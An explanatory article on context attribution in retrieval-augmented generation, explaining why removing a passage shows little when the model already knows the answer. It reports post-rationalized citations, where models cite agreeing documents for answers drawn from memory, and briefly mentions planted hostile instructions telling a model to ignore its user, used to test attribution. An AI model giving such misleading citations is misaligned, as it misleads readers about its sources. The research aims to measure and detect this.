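# Testing whether a language model used a passage when it already knew the answer

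## Removing a passage to test whether a model used it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. With access to these numbers, a tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to any answer under any prompt, not just the answer it prints.

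A model can answer from its context or from its parametric knowledge. The context is the text the model receives with the question, such as an article a user pastes in or a page a search tool fetches. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what the model learned in training and can state without seeing a source. It is named after the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model can name the capital of Germany from memory, but it needs a document to report what a particular firm pays for its employees' dinners.

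Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) note in *AttriBoT* that this lets the model work with information missing from its training data. Many RAG systems also print citations, and readers will naturally assume that the model took each claim from the cited passage, when it may have come from the model's memory. Some systems write the answer first and look for a supporting document afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation made this way cannot reflect how the answer arose. A citation written together with the answer may reflect this, but is not guaranteed to.

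### The ablation score

The obvious test is to remove the passage and see whether the answer changes. Researchers call this ablation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach to context attribution, the task of tracing a generated statement back to the parts of the context that led to it.

Let X be the question, C the set of passages in the prompt, c one of those passages, and Y the answer that the model gave when all the passages were there. The ablation score of c is

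log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without c, X)

where p(Y | C, X) is the probability the model assigns to Y when it has the passages C and the question X in front of it. Y stays fixed throughout. The tester does not ask for a new answer after the deletion, but computes how probable the old one has become under the shortened prompt.

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the score depends on the factor by which the passage multiplied the answer's probability. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the passage doubled the probability, and a score of 4.6 means it raised it a hundredfold. Zero means the passage made no difference, and a negative score means it distracted the model and made the answer less probable. The threshold for counting a score is a convention. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) called a sentence relevant if removing it changed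 the answer's probability by a factor of at least two, and found that only a handful of sentences met that standard even when the context contained a great many.

Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant, "How much can I claim for dinner in Oslo?", and the retrieval system supplies three passages from the staff handbook. One reads "Dinner in Oslo: up to 420 kroner." The others cover hotel bookings and train tickets. The model answers "420 kroner". It gives this answer a probability of 0.9 with all three passages present and 0.01 without the dinner passage, so the dinner passage's ablation score is log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. If deleting the hotel passage leaves the probability at 0.9, that passage scores zero. In this case the tester can safely conclude that the model took the figure from the dinner passage, because the figure appears nowhere else in the prompt and the model could not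 have learned a private handbook in training.

In a longer answer, a passage may account for only a single date, and a score for the whole answer would hide its effect among hundreds of other tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore let the tester select one statement and measure the probability of that statement alone, with the earlier part of the response left in place. The tester can also choose how much to remove, from a whole document to a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, and can replace the text with a placeholder instead of deleting it.

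Scoring passages this way, one at a time, is called leave-one-out removal. It requires one run of the model on the full prompt and another for every passage, which for a long context can take far more computation than writing the answer did. Much recent work reduces this computation without changing what a deletion can show. Liu and colleagues reuse the computation that successive prompts share, score whole paragraphs before sentences, and use a small model in place of a larger one from the same family. Together these steps can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. ContextCite deletes random subsets of the sentences and fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sentences remain. The weight on each sentence is its score. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models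 for Context Attribution*, treat every token of the prompt as a unit to remove. They prove that, under an assumption about how stably the model responds, the number of runs needed depends only on the desired precision and not on the length of the prompt.

A tester can also remove the whole context and compare log p(Y | C, X) with log p(Y | X), the log-probability of the answer given the question alone. This measures the passages' combined effect, which can differ sharply from their leave-one-out scores. Suppose the handbook gives the Oslo figure in two passages, and the retrieval system supplies both. Deleting either one leaves the other in place, so the model still answers "420 kroner" and both passages score close to zero. Deleting the whole context reduces the probability of that answer to almost nothing, which shows that the model depended on the context despite the low scores.

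### Necessity and sufficiency

A passage is necessary for an answer if the model loses the answer without it, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that passage alone. Each of the two Oslo passages is sufficient, but neither is necessary. If an employee instead asks how much more she can claim in Oslo than in Bergen, and each city has its own passage, both passages are necessary and neither is sufficient. Leave-one-out removal tests only for necessity. Testing for sufficiency requires keeping the passage and deleting the rest.

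The pair is older than retrieval systems of the present kind. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built it into *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify texts and mark the snippets behind their decisions. They removed the marked snippets and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, a quantity they named comprehensiveness, and they asked separately whether the snippets held enough to reach the decision. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, applied the same idea to citations. For a statement r and the set E of sentences that it cites, they define

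drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

with the question and the earlier part of the response present in every term. The drop is the ablation score again, for several sentences at once, and a large one indicates necessity. The hold compares the cited sentences by themselves with the full context. If it lies near zero or above, the model needed nothing more than those sentences. When one adds the two, the full-context term cancels and leaves log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E): how probable the statement is given only the cited text, set against how probable it is given everything else.

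The same tests can use accuracy instead of probabilities. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure a model's accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the passages that an attribution method ranks highest, and with everything except those passages. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly with no context and 80% with the full context, a gain of 60 points. If the top passages alone bring accuracy to 70%, they recover 50 of the 60 points, a sufficiency of 0.83. If removing them lowers accuracy to 50%, the model loses 30 of the 60 points, a necessity of 0.5. Both scores are divided by the gain from the context, so they are meaningful only when the context improves accuracy.

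### Supporting a statement and contributing to it

Whether a passage is necessary or sufficient for a model's output is a separate question from whether it supports that output. The word "attribution" covered both for years, until Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separated them in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports a statement, which may repeat the source word for word, paraphrase it or follow from it. A contributive source is one that mattered to the model's production of the statement. Corroboration can be judged from the statement and the source alone, so, they observe, a statement keeps its corroborative sources even if another model produces it. To judge contribution, one has to compare what the model does with and without the source.

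Worledge and colleagues were mainly concerned with training data, so "without the source" meant a model trained afresh with one document left out. In one of their examples, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Under one of their definitions, a training document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 metres", which is the same fact in other units. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context, where the comparison is far easier because deleting a passage from a prompt requires no retraining.

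A passage can contribute to an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a passage and states something false, no text in the prompt supports the statement, but the misread passage caused it, and a removal test should find that passage. A passage can also support an answer that the model didn't take from it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" with two documents in its prompt, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have answered from memory and cited whichever document agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the citation which one happened.

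They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Automatic checkers mostly test for support. Support is a reasonable proxy for causal effect in many cases, and there is some evidence that the two tend to go together. When Chuang and colleagues chose citations and trained models using the sum of drop and hold, which measures only contribution, their models improved by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark that grades how well citations support the statements they accompany. But the proxy fails when it is unclear whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. Abbas and colleagues identified answers from memory by replacing a fact in the passages with a false one and asking again. In the four larger of the six models they tested, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about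 the same share as among claims from the passages. A standard program for checking support did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

### Who relies on the test

This question matters most directly to people who check citations. Wallat and colleagues single out legal research and medical question answering, where the documents are hard to judge and misplaced trust does harm. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found a lower rate, with about one in seven citations unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The gap between the two estimates is a reason to care how a passage's contribution is measured. Khan and Bhuyan also found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning to answer correctly cited no more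 faithfully than the model they started from.

Engineers use removal to debug retrieval. In slides for a 2025 conference talk on *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores can show which retrieved text a model uses, which may not be the text a human reader would pick. Cohen-Wang and colleagues rebuilt the prompt from only the highest-scoring sentences, and an 8-billion-parameter model then answered questions more accurately than it had with the full context. They also planted hostile instructions in the context, such as ones telling a model to ignore its user, and their method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Such planted instructions are close to an ideal case for deletion, because nothing else in the prompt or the model's memory would have led it to the attacker's answer.

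Removal can also check a model's explanation of its decision. A model may point to a snippet that people find convincing but that played no part in the decision. DeYoung and colleagues call such an explanation plausible but not faithful. Agreement with human judges cannot reveal the problem, because the judges see only whether the snippet makes sense. Deleting the snippet at least tests whether the model's output changes without it.

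In all these uses, a low score is taken as a sign that the passage mattered little. The slides by Liu and colleagues label such a passage "unimportant", and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect attribution to assign a statement to no part of the context when the model answers from what it learned in training. Yet *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field still has no reliable way to verify whether retrieved text governs what a model writes. In the question about Germany, the model will still answer "Berlin" with much the same confidence after the document naming the capital is deleted, whether or not it had relied on that document. A score near zero may therefore mean that the model ignored the passage, or only that it could have given the same answer without it.

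## Why removal can show nothing when the model knows the answer

The ablation score has an upper limit, which depends on how well the model would do without the passage. A probability cannot exceed 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the first term of the score, log p(Y | C, X), is never above zero. It follows that

ablation score of c ≤ −log p(Y | C without c, X)

The more probable the answer is without the passage, the less removing the passage can lower its probability. This limit applies even if the model copied the answer from the passage.

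In this invented example, a model answers two questions, each with and without a passage that states the answer outright. Asked for the capital of Germany, it gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.97 with the passage and 0.90 without it. The passage's score is log(0.97/0.90), or 0.075 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), and its highest possible score is −log 0.90, or 0.105. Asked for the dinner allowance in Oslo, the model gives "420 kroner" a probability of 0.97 with the handbook passage and 0.02 without it. That passage's score is 3.88, and its highest possible score is 3.91. The second score is about fifty times the first, even though the model is equally sure of both answers when it has the passages.

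Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a passage as relevant if removing it at least halves the answer's probability. No passage can meet this standard if the model gives the answer a probability above one half without it, because the probability with the passage cannot exceed one. This is an example of masking, in which the ablation score is near zero because the model could also produce the answer from memory.

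The linear model in ContextCite predicts the logit of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit and magnifies small differences near the ceiling. On that scale the Berlin passage scores 1.28 and the Oslo passage 7.37, so the gap shrinks from a factor of fifty to a factor of six. But the logit doesn't help when masking is complete: if the model had given "Berlin" a probability of 0.97 both with and without the passage, the score would be zero on either scale.

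Masking is most severe for short answers, such as a name or a date. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a model that knows a fact will rarely predict the exact sentence it used to state it. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9 without the passage, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.12, and the ceiling on the passage's score rises to 2.1. The passage can then score highly just because it supplies the wording of a fact the model already knew. Trinh and colleagues ask separately whether the text of a segment contributes to a response and whether the knowledge in it does.

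### Two causes, each enough

Deletion applies what philosophers call the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but it misses some causes. In his example, Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Bob would have died from either dose alone, so by the but-for test neither dose counts as a cause, though plainly both are. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough.

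A passage that states a fact the model knows corresponds to Jane, and the model's memory corresponds to Julie. The answer doesn't depend on either one alone. The analogy leaves open what happened inside the model. The model may have copied "Berlin" from the passage without using its memory, recalled "Berlin" without using the passage, or drawn on both, with each raising the probability of the same token. Only the last case is overdetermination in the strict sense. Philosophers call it preemption when one sufficient cause blocks another from contributing. In all three cases, the model still answers "Berlin" when the passage is deleted.

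Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes the argument about a different kind of deletion, in which researchers switch off one component of a neural network at a time, such as a single neuron, and watch how the output changes. In Mueller's example, two neurons can each drive a third close to its maximum. When both are active, the third rises only slightly higher because its response levels off. Switching off either one therefore changes almost nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. The probability of an answer levels off in the same way as it approaches 1, which is why the ablation score has a ceiling.

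Mueller also considers preemption, in which some components have an effect only after another component has been switched off. Researchers have observed this in language models. He thinks deletion would still find the main component and miss only the backup. That holds if the backup is weaker, but if it is just as good, switching off the main component doesn't change the output, so the test misses both. Memory of a well-known fact is often an equally good backup.

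Mueller limits his claim by noting that causes in a neural network usually add up, and that deletion can find a component that adds a measurable amount to the effect. As of 2024, nobody had shown a group of fully redundant components that were all active at once in a large language model. Removal can likewise detect a passage when the model's memory supplies only a weak guess, because the passage then adds a good deal and the score is positive. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.4 without the passage and 0.97 with it, the passage scores 0.89, which is well below the Oslo passage's 3.88 but clearly above zero.

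Two passages that state the same fact mask each other, just as memory masks a passage. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. They found that 19.5% of the questions in their main sample had a copy of the answer outside the location named in the benchmark's answer key. For example, one question asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The key points to a chart on page 7, but the figure, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34.

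Yuan and colleagues then hid evidence from four models and checked which correct answers survived. When they hid only the location in the key, between 76% and 94% of the answers survived. When they hid every copy they had found, between 20% and 53% did. Each figure rests on only 25 to 32 questions, and a language model did the first round of annotation, with two people checking a sample. But in every model, survival was 41 to 56 percentage points lower when they hid every copy. A tester who hid only one copy would have concluded, for about half of these answers, that the model did not need the document.

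If a passage is repeated, you can delete all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues tested an automatic search for copies that closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding them all. But you can't delete the model's memory this way, because it is not in the prompt. Even with every known copy hidden, 53% of the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, survived. Some of these may have come from memory, and others from copies that the annotators missed or from clues elsewhere in the document.

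Running the test in reverse does not help either. Mueller recommends switching a component on where it was inactive as well as off where it was active. For a passage, switching it on means adding it to an empty context and computing log p(Y | c, X) − log p(Y | X). Each of two identical passages would score highly when added alone, so the reversed test solves the problem of copies. But the new score also has a ceiling, −log p(Y | X), which is low for the facts that the model already knows.

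The model's own response can also hide a passage's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," where the birth year comes from the context. If a tester deletes the source but leaves the first sentence in place, the second sentence's score changes little, because the model can work out the age from the birth year it has already written.

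### Teaching a model the facts and measuring again

Editing the prompt can't delete a model's memory, but a researcher can add one by training the model on new material, then compare its scores before and after. Trinh and colleagues did this with three open models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 billion and with 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model (continued its training) on a collection of cybersecurity documents and tested it on 1,987 multiple-choice questions from a cybersecurity knowledge benchmark.

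Each question came with six segments of text, three from the collection used in fine-tuning and three from a second collection that the fine-tuning left out, so the researchers knew which segments the model had trained on. To choose them, the researchers searched each collection with the question and its correct answer, had GPT-4o rate the ten best matches for relevance, and kept the top three. They then shuffled the six segments and had GPT-4o join them into one document, with markers to show where each segment began. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 and from 53.8% to 96.8% for the smaller Qwen3.

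They then scored the segments with four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. The first three use the probability of the response. TracLLM combines a segment's deletion score with its score when added to an empty context. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal representations of the response's tokens with those of the context's tokens.

The clearest result is that scores from the three probability-based methods shifted lower after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's barely changed. The ceiling would produce this pattern. A model that has learned the answers gives them a higher probability without the segments, so any method based on that probability has less room to show an effect.

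The researchers also ranked the six segments by score before and after fine-tuning, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and the measure gives the most weight to agreement at the top of the list.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
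| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. Two random orderings of six segments would agree at about 0.31 to 0.33 on this measure, so several entries are barely above chance. Rankings this unstable may have carried little information even before the fine-tuning, because the researchers had picked all six segments for relevance to the same question, and the segments may well repeat one another. The results for the original Qwen3 32B suggest such repetition. The segment that TracLLM ranked highest recovered 86% of the benefit of the full context when kept alone, but removing it lost only 25%.

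Trinh and colleagues also did not run a control. Any further training can change a model's confidence and reorder segments with similar scores. A control would fine-tune a copy of each model for as long on documents about something else, then score the same segments again, to show how much of the change came from learning these particular facts. The downward shift is what masking should produce, and the unequal response of the four methods supports that explanation, but without a control we can't tell how much of the reordering was also due to masking.

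Their accuracy-based scores need even more caution, because the paper divides them by the accuracy gain from the full context but does not report that gain. If the context raises accuracy by 30 points, a one-point change moves the score by 0.03, but if it raises accuracy by only two points, the same change moves the score by 0.5. For Llama 3, every necessity and sufficiency score from three of the four methods is a multiple of one eighth, after rounding. With nearly two thousand questions, that would be a strange coincidence unless the context added only a handful of correct answers or the researchers computed these scores on a small subset. The comparisons between methods on Llama 3 could therefore depend on one or two questions.

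The last part of the experiment tested whether the scores could reveal a segment's source. Trinh and colleagues used each method's scores to label a segment "context" if its score was relatively high and "memory" if removing it had little effect. Half of the segments belonged to each class, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best method was right 52% of the time. The AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5) was also close to 0.5.

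This result is less surprising than it may look, because the researchers kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any context and the original model got wrong. Since the fine-tuned model already knows these answers, removing any of the six segments changes little, even one it never trained on. A segment's deletion score depends on whether the model can answer without it, regardless of the source recorded in its label. The choice of questions made this outcome nearly certain, but the test still shows that a segment's source can't be inferred from its deletion score.

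More accurate estimates of the ablation score would not have helped. Researchers usually grade an attribution method by how well it predicts the effects of further deletions. ContextCite did very well by this test on ordinary question answering, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual effects for Llama 3 on one dataset. But Trinh and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect masking, because it also relies on deletion. A method can correctly predict that deleting a passage will change nothing even when the model used that passage.

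### What a zero means

A score near zero shows that the model would have given the same answer with about the same probability without the passage. An engineer who wants shorter prompts can therefore drop the passage without losing the answer, and an auditor can conclude that the user would have received this answer even if the retrieval system had failed to find the passage.

A low attribution score does not show that the model ignored the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn in their list of the method's limits that a user may see "a low attribution score even for a source that supports a statement". They explain that this happens when the model already knows the information from its training and does not rely on the context. The score tests only whether the model knows the information. If it does, the score will be low whether or not the model relied on the passage, so concluding that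 it did not rely on the passage requires other evidence.

Trinh and colleagues and Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret the same low score differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define contribution as the effect of removal, so a low score is correct for a passage that the model can do without. Trinh and colleagues hold that a segment that contributed before fine-tuning still contributes afterwards, so a faithful method should give it the same rank as before. Their example is a page of software documentation stating that a particular command works in version 1 of a library. The model may already know this, but a user who wants to check the claim still needs the page, and a system that discards low-scoring text would remove it.

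The example is a good reason to keep the page, because the page supports the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the page still contributes to it. After fine-tuning, the model may recall what it used to look up. If so, a method that ranked the page as before would be wrong about the model. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the score would drop either way.

Some evidence suggests that models use passages even when they could answer without them. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either source would have been enough, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. When the researchers paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages, the probe classified 92% as coming from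 memory, so it was not just detecting that text was present. If the probe is right, most near-zero removal scores on familiar facts belong to passages that the model did use.

But nobody has an independent record of where those answers came from, so the 87.1% is the probe's estimate, not a measured rate. The probe also did worse when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage. A passage that suffices to answer a question will usually contain the answer too, so the probe may partly be detecting those words. The finding gives a reason to doubt that the model ignored a passage whenever removing it has no effect, but it doesn't show that the model used the passage.

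Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether the answer needs a particular region of a document, whether it depends on a fact that the document states, and which copy of that fact the model read. Hiding one region answers the first question, and hiding every copy of the fact answers the second. No pattern of hiding shows which copy the model read, because any copy would have been enough. The same is true when one of the copies is in the model's memory.

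The meaning of a zero therefore depends on whether the model can answer without any passages, which a tester can check by asking the question alone. If the model fails, memory cannot be masking anything, and a zero for one passage suggests that another supplied the answer. If the model succeeds, the tester needs a different comparison, because the model will answer correctly from memory when the passage is deleted. Replacing the passage with a false statement would give the model text that contradicts its memory.

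### Rewards and refusals that depend on removal

Masking causes more harm when a system acts on the scores automatically. Chuang and colleagues used the sum of drop and hold as a reward for citations. This sum compares the statement's probability given only the cited sentences with its probability given everything else. For each statement in a response, their system sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones.

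In another example with invented numbers, the model could not have made the statement without the documents. The statement has a probability of 0.97 when the right citation is the only text and 0.02 when that citation is removed from the full context, so the reward for that citation is 3.88. For an irrelevant citation the two probabilities are swapped and the reward is −3.88, a difference of almost 8 nats.

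Now suppose the statement is that Berlin is the capital of Germany. With the right citation, the two probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.92, giving a reward of 0.05. With an irrelevant one, they might be 0.91 and 0.97, giving a reward of −0.06. The right citation still has the higher reward, but only by about a tenth of a nat, and a chance difference in wording could reverse the order. Citing nothing, which the format allows, would give −0.075. The system picks the option with the highest reward, however small the margin, so on familiar facts it may be choosing, and then training on, something close to noise.

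Repeated facts also distort the reward. If two sentences state the same unfamiliar fact, citing either one gives a reward of about zero, because the other keeps the statement probable after the cited one is removed. Citing both gives 3.88. The reward therefore pushes the model to cite every copy, although the reader needs only one. Chuang and colleagues guard against long citations in general by excluding most candidates above 384 tokens and lengthening some of the rejected examples so that the model does not simply learn to cite more.

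In practice, using their method to choose among sampled citations raised the average citation score on their benchmark from 73.8 to 77.5 without training, and training followed by the same selection raised it to 79.1. Selection helped about as much on questions based on Wikipedia, where one would expect a model to know many of the answers, as on government reports. Masking evidently does not ruin the reward on average. But the averages combine familiar and unfamiliar statements, and the grader, GPT-4o, judged only whether the cited text supports the statement. The results are therefore a reason to trust that these citations give the reader better support, but not that they show what the model used. Trinh and colleagues name this reward as a case where treating attribution scores as direct evidence could mislead.

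This problem is more serious for a system that refuses to answer when removal has no effect. Yuan and colleagues describe a method called EVICT, which is meant to catch answers that the model did not base on the document. It hides the part of a document image that the model cites, asks the question again, and withholds the answer if it has not changed. They acknowledge that the method will wrongly withhold answers when the evidence is duplicated, and they advise against using it for questions about charts, where most of the unchanged answers were correct. Memory can cause the same error. When the model already knows a fact that the document confirms, the system can withhold a correct answer supported by both.

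## Finding out what the model answers without the passage

To interpret an ablation score, a tester needs the model's closed-book answer, which is its answer to the question without the passage. One query is rarely enough, since a model may answer one wording of the question correctly and fail on another.

### Asking the question alone

The tester first asks the question without the passage, keeping all other settings the same as in the real test. She then rewords the question several ways and samples several answers to each wording. For each wording, she records whether the answers are right and the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. She then sorts the questions into known, partly known and unknown.

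Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) turned these steps into a fixed procedure, SliCK, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They wanted to know which facts would be new to a model before they trained it on them. They put each question into ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, for which it draws tokens at random, favouring the probable ones. This gave them 170 answers per question.

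A question was "highly known" if all ten greedy answers were right, and "maybe known" if only some were. It was "weakly known" if no greedy answer was right but at least one sampled answer was, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. For example, the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, was maybe known because the model correctly answered "Punta Gorda" under some prompts but answered "Belmopan" under others. Overall, 24% of the questions were highly known, 23% maybe known, 17% weakly known and 36% unknown.

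A tester who relied on one greedy answer per question would have classed all the weakly known questions, and some of the maybe known ones, as unknown. The weakly known questions alone are more than a quarter of those the model could sometimes answer.

The labels don't show how much masking to expect, so the probability matters too. SliCK counts a question as known even if the answer turns up only once in 160 samples, but that answer has a probability of about 0.006, so the passage could still score about 5 and masking is negligible. If the answer's probability is 0.4, the score can't exceed 0.9. If a provider doesn't release probabilities, the share of correct samples is a rough substitute. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses 32 samples per question and sets the threshold at 85% correct for "highly known" and 30% for "maybe known".

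Sampling can also miss knowledge altogether. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 15% chance of appearing among 160 samples. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case where a model knows an answer perfectly by the paper's measure but is very unlikely to produce it even once. Knowledge that the model can't access can't hide the effect of a passage, but a different prompt may elicit that knowledge.

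In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. In one, the model saw the source text up to just before the answer and had to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. In the other, it got questions without the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the source text, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked directly without a reasoning step.

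Deleting only the sentence with the answer leaves the model with much the same cue. When the model sees the rest of the article, it may recall a fact that it seemed not to know when asked the bare question. The closed-book test should therefore include the prompt with that sentence removed. If the model reasons in the real test, it should also reason in the closed-book test, because letting a model think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that it held but could not recall directly.

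The tester also has to decide how many wordings of a question must elicit the right answer for it to count as known. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer counted a name as known if any of three prompts elicited it. They did this to keep names the model knew out of the unknown group, and accepted that they would discard some usable examples. Calderon and colleagues required a model to answer all four of their questions about a fact correctly more than half the time, which keeps lucky answers out of the known group. A tester can use both rules, calling a question known only if it passes the strict one, unknown only if it fails the lenient one, and partly known otherwise.

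Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but lucky guesses also count as correct. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m. With four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers would score 55% on average. Repeating each question with the options shuffled helps distinguish knowledge from guessing, because a model that guesses independently among four options each time has only about a 3% chance of getting more than half of eight attempts right.

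Multiple choice also measures recognition, which is easier than recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the source text named two things, but not when they could choose the answer from a list. The closed-book test should take the same form as the test with the passage, because a model that recognises an answer on a list may not be able to produce it when asked an open question.

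### Popularity as a rough proxy

Because running hundreds of queries per question is expensive, researchers often estimate what a model knows from how famous the subject is. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured fame by monthly Wikipedia page views. Of the ten models they tested, the strongest was a version of GPT-3, for which the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4. For one of the smallest models, it was about 0.1. The GPT-3 model correctly answered about 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular.

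A correlation of 0.4 is useful for choosing a sample with a wide range of familiarity, but too weak for labelling individual questions. Page views also change over time and, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, may not reflect how often people discuss a subject on the web. Popularity hardly matters for some kinds of question. Models named the right country for obscure places about as often as for famous ones, probably because a place's name gives a clue to its country. They also often answered "red" when asked for a colour.

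Such guesses don't show that the model learned the fact, but they mask a passage's effect just as well as memory does. The closed-book probability therefore predicts masking better than popularity does, because it includes guesses.

### An empty prompt is not a neutral baseline

Deleting every passage removes the information in them, but it also changes the task. Any instruction to use the documents no longer refers to anything, and the prompt looks like an ordinary quiz question. A model may answer freely from memory in that setting but rely on memory less when the prompt includes a document, whatever the document contains.

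In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to write about each of 200 Wikipedia topics, supplying up to 50 short factual sentences per topic. The models added the most sentences from memory when they had no context and far fewer once they had the first four sentences, even though the context largely agreed with what they wrote unaided. Some of this drop occurs because Tao and colleagues counted any sentence that followed from the context as contextual, including those the model would have written anyway.

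Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect more directly in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, using passages that did not contain the answer. They first asked six models multiple-choice questions with no passage and kept, for each model, only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt. The documents covered the same kind of fact, so a question about one person's occupation came with text about other people's occupations. The options were the right answer, a wrong one of the same type, and "unknown".

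The table gives the percentage of "unknown" answers on one of their datasets, which draws on PopQA. The neutral instruction told the model to combine the given information with its own knowledge. The second said the information was insufficient and told the model to use its own knowledge. The third told it to start by writing down what it knew.

| Model | Neutral | Trust your knowledge | State your knowledge first |
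|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 23.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.6 |

Five of the six models chose "unknown" for about half or more of the questions they had just answered correctly. They still had the knowledge after seeing the documents, since they recovered nearly all of it under the third instruction. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because models practise answering either from a supplied text or from memory, and rarely from both.

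These figures probably overstate the suppression a little. A question qualified if the model answered it correctly once, and with two real options, some of those answers must have been guesses. Asking the questions again without a passage would have shown how many correct answers disappear by chance. But chance can hardly explain why GPT-4o's rate fell from 50% to under 1% when only the instruction changed.

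Jeripity Venkata (2026) cites this result too broadly in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, describing it as models disregarding their own answers in over 60% of cases across three domains. Cheng and colleagues give that figure for scientific knowledge, and o1 was far below it on the PopQA questions. Jeripity Venkata's own experiments test five newer models, including GPT-5.5, against a bare-question baseline. But the passages contradict the right answer, so the experiments don't test what an unrelated passage does.

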